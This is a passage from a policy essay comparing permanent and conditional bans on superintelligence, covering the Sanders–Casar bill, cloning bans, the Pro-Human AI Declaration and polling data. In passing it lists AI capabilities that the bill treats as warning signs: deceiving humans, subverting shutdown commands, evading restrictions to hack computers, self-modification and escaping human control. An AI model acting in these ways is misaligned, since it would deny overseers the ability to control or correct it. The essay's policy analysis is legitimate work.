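Human cloning got permanent bans and genome editing got mostly moratoria, probably because editing has potential patients. A couple who would pass on a serious disease might one day use it to have a healthy child. Very few people need a genetic copy of anybody, so it is easy to give up cloning forever. Superintelligence is closer to genome editing in this respect, since many people hope it will cure their diseases, and a politician who promised never to allow it would have to answer them.

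### How far cloning resembles AI

Opponents of superintelligence cite cloning for different purposes. The open letter of March 2023 cited it to support a six-month pause, while Ishual and co-authors cite it as a model for a ban that is hard to overturn. Legally, the cloning bans aren't very hard to overturn, since European governments can leave their protocol within months and Parliament replaced the British Act by an ordinary vote. The bans last because few people have a reason to challenge them.

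AI companies and their investors have strong reasons to attack a ban on superintelligence. No one stood to make much money from cloning babies, though research cloning had more commercial potential. In November 2004, during the UN negotiations, Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research, and governments that hoped for a share of the new industry had a motive to protect it. The financial stakes in AI are larger, since companies spend more than $3 billion on a single large data centre.

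Governments also did not fear that a rival could dominate the world by cloning humans, as Donald Trump expects the winner of the AI race to do. A country lost almost nothing by banning cloning on its own, so many did so without waiting for a treaty, and the failure of the UN treaty did little harm to the effort against cloning. A similar failure could wreck a ban on superintelligence, because a country that stopped work on its own might fear for its security.

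Human cloning also involves a clear act that legislators can prohibit, placing a cloned embryo in a womb, and a genetic test of the baby can show whether it happened. Even so, Britain got the legal definition wrong in 1990. Making a superintelligence involves no comparable act, and its developers may not know in advance how capable a new system will be.

A single violation of a superintelligence ban could also do far more harm. The Bush council accepted that someone might break its cloning ban, and thought it enough that nobody could do so with impunity. Cloning one baby would wrong that child, but the ban could continue. If one company built an uncontrollable superintelligence, it might kill everyone, leaving nobody to enforce the ban. A ban on superintelligence therefore has to work nearly every time. It may be easier to enforce, though, because training an advanced AI model for now takes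 a huge building full of scarce chips, while someone could attempt cloning in an ordinary fertility clinic.

A dignity-based ban on superintelligence would also need a new argument. The argument against cloning is that choosing a particular child's genes violates that child's dignity. Building a superintelligence doesn't involve designing a child, so opponents would have to show that the machine violates everyone else's dignity. Habermas's idea about equality might help if people came to feel that the machine had shaped their lives without their consent. But that would depend on how its owners used it, and a rule against such uses might be enough without a ban on building it.

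The permanent bans on cloning have also never been tested by a safe procedure that many people wanted. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly. They had placed 79 embryos in surrogate mothers, which led to two live births. Lin wrote in September 2026 that no scientific evidence showed anyone had cloned a human being. So far, people who object only to the danger and people who object to cloning itself have been able to support the same laws. If cloning a child became as safe as IVF, and enough infertile couples asked for it, governments would have to decide whether dignity was still a good enough reason to refuse.

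## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a permanent ban joined to a temporary pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) would prohibit superintelligence in the United States, with no condition for lifting the prohibition. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Legislators could ban human cloning permanently without thinking much about when the ban should end, because hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby, but some of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

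On the day of the announcement, two other House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Casar has criticized relying on voluntary commitments that depend on each company's tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

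### What the Act would forbid

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The definition in the summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition may have included products already on sale. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and if the company's president was right that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the definition would probably have covered it.

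The bill itself sets a higher threshold than the summary. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A machine that equalled a competent professional at every desk job but surpassed nobody would meet the summary's definition but not this one. The bill's threshold is still lower than the 2025 Statement's, which is "essentially all" cognitive tasks. People could also disagree about which humans to use for the comparison, since a system could beat the average person at most tasks years before it beat the best specialists.

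A system would also count as a superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test concerns ability, so even a perfectly obedient machine would still count if it had the means. ControlAI's British draft takes a similar approach.

A company might build a superintelligence without knowing it, so the sponsors also want to ban systems that show warning signs. According to Reason, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability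 to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The sponsors' 3 September announcement also mentioned systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

The pause would start immediately and apply to systems whose training took 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, the same figure that PauseAI proposed in 2024. After the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

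Anyone who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty". Their summary doesn't define the term, but it usually means that the authorities dissolve the company. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody had built.

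A domestic ban would not stop a laboratory in Shenzhen or London, so the bill also makes it American policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the treaties.

### Who could end each restriction

The "permanent" ban on superintelligence has no expiry date, so it would last until Congress enacted a law to end it. The department could not lift the ban by itself, even if every scientist on its advisory board thought the danger had passed.

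The pause would need no further vote and would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. But creating a federal regulator takes time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later and issued its first major mortgage rules in January 2013. At that pace, the AI pause would last about two and a half years, five times as long as the pause requested in the 2023 letter.

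Senators could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. A president who disliked the pause would have a reason to shorten it by quickly filling the posts with people who would write lax rules. Either outcome could be lawful, because the sponsors' condition is that an agency exists and has completed the required paperwork.

The threshold would also weaken over time. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the figure in MIRI's treaty paper, then after two and a half years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about a sixteenth of the operations, and the new model would fall outside the pause. The ban on superintelligence would not weaken in this way, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how much computing power was used to train it.

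The rule on precursor traits makes it harder to tell whether the pause would be temporary. Existing language models can deceive people, at least in tests, and they help programmers write the code for new AI. If the department interpreted the traits broadly, it might find that no leading model qualified for a charter, and companies would still be unable to build such models after the pause officially ended. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might allow some models to qualify. But nobody knows whether developers can reliably remove a model's capacity to deceive while leaving it useful.

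The table compares these restrictions with Sanders' earlier bill on data centres, Casar's idea for a narrower law and the British bill.

| Restriction | What it covers | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's ban | Superintelligence | A new act of Congress |
| The Act's rule on precursors | Systems with any of six traits | A new act of Congress, though a company might comply by removing the trait |
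| The Act's pause | Systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Data-centre moratorium, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Laws that meet a list of conditions, one of which expressly ends the moratorium |
| Casar's narrower bill, an idea in November 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | "Better control", not further defined |
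| British bill, September 2026 | AI able to overpower or get around the state | A new act of Parliament |

### Reasons about control, and a ban that ignores it

The sponsors argue for the ban mainly because they think nobody can control the technology. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar warned of AI models so powerful that "they cannot be properly controlled", and Sanders wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". Someone who fears only loss of control could make the same argument. Yet neither of the bill's tests for superintelligence depends on whether anybody controls the system, so a company that built one would break the law even if it had completely solved the control problem.

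Sanders came closer to reconciling the two in a post on X, reported by Axios, that called for a permanent ban on a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". If being beyond control is part of the definition, someone in the "not yet" camp can support a permanent ban, because a machine that people could control would not count as a superintelligence and could be built without lifting the ban. But the bill does not include that definition.

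The announcement also cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way of holding the companies "to their words". The companies promised to stop until they had adequate safeguards, so a pause enforces their promises fairly well, but a permanent ban goes beyond them.

A permanent ban can be a sensible response to a temporary worry. If investors knew the ban would end when certain tests were passed, some would keep paying for laboratories and data centres in preparation, much as the campaigners at ETC Group expected the biotech industry to wait out a five-year ban on cloning. A ban with no stated end would make that spending less attractive. It would also leave the decision to lift the ban to Congress rather than to a regulator that the industry might come to influence. Sanders comes close to this second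 reason when he says that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". On this reading, requiring a new law is a way to secure public agreement, although people outside the United States would have no vote.

The drawback is that Congress could lift the ban without any evidence of safety. If legislators became convinced that China was about to build a superintelligence, they might repeal the ban within days. A clause requiring evidence of safety could not stop them, since one Congress cannot bind the next, but opponents of repeal could cite it.

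Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes two of them, and both seem closer to "not yet" than to "never". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of "the current path" and said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". His wording leaves open whether he would support developing superintelligence in a different way or at a later date.

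Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Cappelletti in a statement that the outcome might be superb or dreadful, and objected to "playing such games". His position is harder to place. His objection is to the gamble, so better odds might remove it. But he may think, as Hans Jonas did, that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity at all, in which case the odds would have to become very good.

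Sanders has other reasons for acting. He told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and could endanger democratic institutions and the financial system. He also objects to leaving the decision to a few "oligarchs". None of these reasons is an argument that humans should remain the most intelligent beings on earth. He evidently doesn't want to abolish the AI industry either, since in June he had introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

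The schoolteacher who fears for human purpose could still fully support the Act, though its sponsors give different reasons for it. Under its first test, the Act would ban a machine that did most human thinking better than people do, even if that machine was safe and popular.

### The data-centre moratorium

Six months earlier, on 25 March 2026, Sanders had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), which would halt data center construction until Congress met a long list of conditions. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was the other sponsor. Noor reported in the Guardian (*Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*) that the lawmakers wanted to "buy time" for strong federal rules.

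The text from the U.S. Senate sets out what Congress would have to do in that time. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release and check that they did not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Congress would need policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to make sure that AI companies' wealth was shared with the public. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities would have the power to refuse them.

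This list might frustrate someone who cares only about extinction. It covers the price of electricity as well as the danger to humanity, and a disagreement about union rules could keep the moratorium in force long after everyone was satisfied about safety. That may be an advantage for Sanders, who worries about all of these things.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for ending the moratorium, because one of the new laws would also have to end it expressly. The same is true of the conditions in the 2025 Statement, whose central sentence the bill quotes in its findings. The prohibition quoted there is conditional, but by September Sanders was proposing an unconditional one.

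This change matters less legally than it seems to. Congress could end either the moratorium or the permanent ban at any time by passing another law, even if it had met none of the moratorium's conditions. The list in the March bill is mainly a statement to voters of what its sponsors think should happen first. Of the three restrictions, only the September bill's pause could end without another vote.

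The March bill would also prohibit American exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Britain, Japan and most other American allies would have to copy much of Sanders' programme or lose these exports.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the bill before Sanders introduced it. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its warning that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity", slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about internet capacity has some basis in the bill's text. A site counts as an AI data centre if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks that use very large amounts of power, whatever its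 owners use it for, so the moratorium could stop some ordinary cloud computing projects. Existing data centres could keep operating, so the effects would depend heavily on how long the moratorium lasted.

### Objections to the Act

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the Act would outlaw AI that people already use. He bases this on the bill's list of precursor traits, not on a claim that today's models are superintelligent. He cites the sponsors, who said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list.

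Some independent evidence supported the first claim. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen acknowledges that people could debate whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the bill covers systems that merely "automate" it.

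The sponsors could reply that all of this is the purpose of the bill. Casar thinks present models are already too powerful to control properly, so it would be odd for him to exempt them. Still, voters who hear about a ban on superintelligence will probably imagine a future machine, and might be surprised to lose an assistant they already use. If the sponsors mean to prohibit current models, they should say so more plainly. Otherwise, they need to narrow the list or explain how companies would remove the traits.

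Schlangen also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they had done. This is a weak objection to a law about extinction, since no one would survive to prosecute the harm afterward. Governments already forbid people to keep anthrax or nerve gas at home, even if they never release any. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the effects of nerve gas are well known, while experts still disagree about which abilities lead to superintelligence.

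His complaint about criminal penalties is stronger. They would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so an engineer could go to prison for a system she had not intended to build. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A law that punished only deliberate violations would be nearly useless here, because developers often discover a model's abilities after training it. Sanders called it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where its technology may go next. That uncertainty would also make it hard for an engineer to know which risks a jury might later consider obvious. The required review of plans before development could help if the department told companies clearly what they may safely try.

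The list of precursors also creates a problem for the "not yet" camp. Researchers who hope to make superintelligence safe need to study systems that deceive people or modify themselves, but the bill would forbid them to possess one. Many also hope that AI will speed up alignment research, but an AI that could do this could probably speed up other AI research too. Dean Ball feared that a conditional ban would prevent the research needed to meet its conditions. The Act sets no such conditions, but it could still make it very difficult to produce the evidence that might persuade Congress to repeal it.

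People would also lose some benefits of AI under the Act. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about "medical breakthroughs". He is partly right about the pause, since most specialised medical systems take far less than the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. However, the ban on precursor traits doesn't appear to depend on size, and a system good at designing vaccines may also be able to help somebody design a virus. The department would have to decide how much of that risk to accept. If superintelligence is the only way to cure some diseases, people with those diseases would have to wait for the Act to be repealed, and the sponsors have not said what they would tell them.

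The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, shares the sponsors' fear but has not endorsed their bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He did not say in those remarks what such an approach would involve. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to end the AI race, so he may prefer to start with a treaty. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

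Sanders agrees that the United States and China would ultimately have to cooperate. In his interview with the Associated Press, he compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison fits Steinhauser's possible order of events better than Sanders's own, because the two leaders agreed in 1987 to destroy their missiles together, with neither going first. It also suggests that a permanent ban might not last. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019.

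A country that stopped first could still show that it was serious, and its negotiators could not be accused of trying to slow down a rival while its own companies raced ahead. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how long the rival would take to catch up and whether a ban on superintelligence would weaken the country's other AI systems. This Act probably would weaken them, because it also includes a temporary pause and covers precursors to superintelligence.

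### Casar's narrower bill

By November Casar was also looking for a narrower bill. Early that month he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement. In an interview for the podcast *Machine Gods*, released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought might even win Republican votes. He said that "until we have better control on the situation", the country could not allow recursive self-improvement to "go unabated".

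In September Casar wanted to ban superintelligence permanently, but here he said "until". He may not have changed his mind, since the two demands concern different things and he still supports the Act, which he pointed to when asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work. But he used the conditional wording for the proposal that he hoped would attract people outside his party. A Republican who wants the United States to lead in AI would find it easier to vote for a delay than for a permanent ban.

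Read literally, "better control" is also a very low standard, since a modest improvement in monitoring would meet it. The scientists who signed the 2025 Statement asked for broad consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the engineer would want at least that much before agreeing to let AI redesign itself.

The Act would not help much in drafting the new bill. Schlangen notes that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The nearest substitute is the Act's first precursor trait, but this covers any system that can automate AI research, including one that only helps human researchers work faster. Casar would have to decide how much human involvement makes the process acceptable. People would disagree, for example, about whether it is recursive self-improvement when a person approves each new model but an AI does everything else.

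A ban on recursive self-improvement would probably delay superintelligence, perhaps by a long time, but human researchers could still build it more slowly. Advocates of "never" would therefore regard the ban as a first step at best. For the "not yet" camp, it would address the most urgent danger and, if drafted carefully, leave most existing products alone. Other Democrats are interested in the same problem. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* describes the threat from automated AI research as significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The liberal think tank wants to begin with a committee, a much weaker measure than a ban.

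### The British bill, and what happens next

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, TIME, 8 September 2026) linked the American proposal to a British one and traced both to the fear that powerful systems would escape human control. Alex Sobel sponsors the British bill, which ControlAI drafted. Like the Act, it is better classed as a permanent ban than a conditional one, although Sobel mostly gives "not yet" reasons for it.

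The American ban would cover more than Sobel's bill, which applies only to AI that could overpower or get around the state. The Act would also ban any AI that outperformed people at most kinds of thinking, however closely its makers supervised it.

Neither bill seems likely to become law in its present form. Sobel's lacks the British government's support. On 2 December, Sanders was still urging Congress to act and called AI a "national emergency", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, including the one on data centres.

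In September, the Associated Press reported that the Act was unlikely to pass, partly because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take over in January, so the sponsors should at least find it easier to get a hearing. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. To get a vote in the new Congress, Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce the bill, and they can decide then whether to keep the ban permanent or add a condition for lifting it.

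## The Pro-Human AI Declaration and the polls: speaking to both camps at once

On 15 September 2026, twelve days after announcing their bill, Sanders and Casar spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, as did Steve Bannon, usually their political opponent. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the event, had published the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. The Declaration is a list of principles with supporters in both camps. It is much longer than the 2025 Statement, and many of its principles would still matter even if somebody built a perfectly safe superintelligence.

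### What the coalition signed

In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The group included church leaders, conservative academics and trade unionists. The Future of Life Institute's page for the meeting lists people from the Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, as well as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI.

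The coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and gathered in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). The institute released it on 4 March with 33 principles under five themes: human control, concentrated power, human experience, liberty, and corporate accountability. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34, perhaps because a working version listed one principle twice.

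The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America signed the declaration. PauseAI and ControlAI also signed, but Stop AI is not among the organisations listed.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) includes a principle titled "No Superintelligence Race", which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence "until" scientists broadly agree that it "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The 2025 Statement set nearly the same two conditions, but "can be done" is easier to satisfy than the Statement's "will be done". "Until" also suggests, unlike the Statement's "not lifted before", that the ban should end once the conditions hold.

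On its own, this clause is a clearer "not yet" than the Statement. The schoolteacher who objects to superintelligence in itself could not honestly sign it, but Roman Yampolskiy endorsed the Declaration without contradicting his views. He thinks permanent control is as impossible as perpetual motion, so he can agree to end the ban when scientists agree on safety, even though he doesn't expect them to.

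The schoolteacher does have a way out, because signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. Signatories could also publish reservations, as Project Liberty Institute did when it noted beside its signature that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work. A group that wanted a permanent ban could presumably have said so in the same way.

### Reasons that would outlast a proof of safety

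None of the other 32 principles contains the word "until". Under these principles, AI should not "supplant the foundational relationships that give life meaning", including family, friendship and faith communities. Humanity "must remain in control", and AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Developers should design AI systems to empower users rather than "enfeeble" them.

If a superintelligence met both conditions for lifting the ban, and people then came to prefer its company to their friends' company, it would break the principle on relationships, however safe it was. But a much weaker chatbot could break the same principle, and a superintelligence that worked only on fusion reactors might not. These principles are permanent limits on what AI may do to people, so they support a permanent ban on building superintelligence only if nobody could keep one within those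 limits.

The principles protect work less than the list of unions might suggest. The preamble warns that machines will replace humans "in most jobs", but no principle says people should keep their jobs. The signatories ask for AI's benefits to be "shared broadly" and for decisions about its role in work to have democratic support. Voters could satisfy both requests by choosing to automate nearly everything and dividing the proceeds fairly, but the schoolteacher would still have lost what he cares about.

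The institute wrote the preamble, and signatories endorse only the principles. This helps MIRI because the preamble criticises an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself", and a hostile reader could apply "altering" to Yudkowsky's plan for enhancing human intelligence. Bourgon endorsed the Declaration without having to accept that sentence.

The clause as written is "not yet", but at the launch supporters gave "never" reasons for it. Max Tegmark, quoted by Dawn, said that companies wanted to build superintelligence "which, by definition, can replace every human job". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Solving alignment would not resolve either complaint.

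### What the speakers wanted in Washington

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people came to the Assembly. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," Sanders told them. He asked Donald Trump to use his summit with Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders's bill would also pause advanced AI, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. In the remarks Stan reports, he did not say whether the treaty's ban should ever end.

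Bannon thought Congress would take too long to slow AI down, so he wanted Trump to act by executive order or similar means. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips, which would make a treaty with Xi harder to negotiate. The two best-known speakers differed more visibly over China than over how long a ban should last.

Others asked for different things. Casar called for an end to the AI arms race, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi (*Scoop*, 2026) that she wanted politicians to make safety "as important as innovation". Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was campaigning for laws to protect children.

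Of the demands that reporters recorded, Sanders's came closest to "never", mainly because of his bill. Bannon's call for a slowdown fits "not yet" better. Weingarten's and Garcia's demands belong to neither camp, since someone could support them without having an opinion on superintelligence. A large turnout at such an event is evidence that many people want AI restrained, but very weak evidence of how long they want superintelligence banned.

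### What the pollsters asked

One survey offered people both answers. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the Statement's definition of superintelligence. It defines "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks.

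Respondents could say that nobody should ever develop such a system, or that developers should first confirm that they can control it and make it safe. They could also say that development should proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The table compares the results with those of two later surveys.

| Survey | Question | Result | Could people answer "never"? |
|---|---|---|---|
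| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once safe and controllable | Yes |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | How should expert-level AI be developed? | 17% never; 40% only once safe and controllable | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support? | 69% agree; 9% disagree | No |
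| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree; 8% disagree | No |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards; 21% ban | No |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation | No |

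The two camps were almost equal in size on superhuman AI. For two answers to the same question in a simple random sample, the margin of error on the gap between them is

1.96 × √((0.30 + 0.34 − 0.04²) / 2000) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

"Not yet" led by 4 points, barely more than chance would easily explain. Weighting the sample to match the population usually widens the margin of error, so the lead may not be real.

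The February poll questioned 1,004 likely voters online. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), they could agree or disagree with a prohibition "until" the conditions were met. Neither answer suited someone who wanted a permanent ban, because agreeing would accept an end to the ban and disagreeing would look like support for the AI companies. The 69% therefore probably includes many people from both camps, and nobody can tell how many from each.

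### How the "outright ban" fared

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Its summary says that most voters prefer safety measures to "an outright ban". But the ban it tested would have barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe. The ban lost by 66% to 21%, but this is almost no evidence about support for "never", because the proposal was a "not yet" one and far broader than a ban on superintelligence.

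The result may not count against "not yet". Since 82% wanted companies to wait until they could demonstrate control and 66% preferred standards to the ban, at least 48% must have given both answers. Those answers can be consistent, because the proposed standards required safeguards to stop AI from evading human control, and a voter could reasonably see them as the way to make companies wait.

In the survey, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When voters had to choose between the ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban, which the AI Policy Institute interprets as a rejection of having no rules more than a wish for prohibition. A question about local data centres gives cleaner evidence, because the wording of the proposed ban stayed the same while the alternative changed. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38%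 when it was one with AI safeguards.

### How firm is "never"?

The 30% who said "never" in 2025 turned down a cautious alternative, waiting for proof of safety, though some may only have been expressing strong disapproval. The group also seems to have paid some attention to the definitions, since at least 13% of respondents rejected superhuman AI forever without saying the same about expert-level AI.

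There are other reasons for caution. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. They also rated a list of risks that included human extinction. If they rated the risks before answering the question about development, as the order of Bryson Gillette's report suggests, the list may have made them more likely to choose "never". But they also rated benefits, and 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

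Knowledge might change their minds, but it is hard to say in which direction. People who gave either of the two cautious answers were more likely than average to say they knew little about AI, and 27% of them had never used an AI tool. But people who scored well on a test about current AI were more worried about extinction. Among high scorers, 79% called that risk a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Neither result separates people who said "never" from those who wanted to wait.

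The survey also doesn't show why anyone chose "never". The schoolteacher would choose it, and so would a member of Stop AI who thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe. A pollster could separate them by asking, "If most scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, would you still want it banned?" Asking the same people again six months later would show how many had changed their minds. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys. That would help, since the only survey here that offered both answers came from an organisation campaigning for a prohibition.

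### Adding the camps together

The institute's most quoted figure from the 2025 survey is 64%, the sum of the 30% and the 34%. In its list of highlights it describes the figure accurately, as people who think superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never exist. Further down it is less careful and puts "(64%)" straight after the words about waiting for scientific agreement, before it mentions "never". A hurried reader would conclude that 64% wanted to wait. (The survey also found 64% support for an immediate pause on advanced AI, which is a different question.)

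Adding the answers together is fair if the question is whether companies should go ahead now, because everyone in the 64% says no. It also produces a majority that neither camp has alone. Tegmark defends this kind of alliance by saying its members agree "that they're all human". He expects them to be on the same side if the choice is between a future for humans and a future for machines. His argument works as long as people see only those two futures. A superintelligence controlled by humans would not clearly belong to either, and the camps disagree about it.

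The sum becomes misleading when someone uses it to support a particular law. A senator who cited the 64% to support the permanent ban in the Sanders bill would be counting many people who had asked for a temporary one. If scientists did agree that superintelligence was safe, the majority against it could disappear. If that agreement satisfied everyone in the 34%, only 30% would still be opposed, and up to 70% might accept superintelligence. The institute calls 73% support for regulation "overwhelming", so it would struggle to argue that 70% was not strong public buy-in.

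Reporting the figures separately avoids this problem. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gave both, put the 30% directly under its headline, and disclosed that the institute funds its publisher. Separate figures give campaigners a weaker headline, though, because each is a minority and only the combined figure is a majority.

### Leading with harms people already see

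At the Assembly, some speakers planned to focus on jobs, child safety and mental health, which they hoped would move voters in the midterms. The institute had already launched "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. People can support a campaign like this without believing that AI might kill everyone. It also answers the criticism, which Axios describes, that talk of an apocalypse is another form of hype for the AI industry and distracts from its effects on people now.

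The risk is that most of these harms have remedies other than a ban. Weingarten praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft to protect students' data. Parents who campaign for safer chatbots might stop campaigning once they get a good law. Politicians can also respond to public anger with measures much smaller than a ban. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, while its speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium on AI. The drop in support for a data-centre ban when voters could choose safeguards instead suggests that smaller measures might satisfy voters.

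Dean Ball feared that a regulator set up to prevent catastrophes would drift towards everyday concerns. Tegmark hopes instead that tests for everyday harms will expand to cover catastrophes. He has predicted that people will "add a few other requirements", such as checking that a model can't help terrorists make biological weapons and that a superintelligence couldn't overthrow the government. Both seem possible, since officials tend to extend rules towards whatever currently alarms the public. But even if Tegmark is right, a superintelligence could pass the tests, so his strategy would lead to "not yet". A supporter who joined because machines might replace human work could end up helping to build a licensing system.

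### Leaving out the end date

"Hit the brakes", "End the AI Arms Race" and "Protect What's Human" don't specify a duration. This lets Sanders and Bannon share a stage and people join before deciding what they think about a safe superintelligence, which many have probably never considered.

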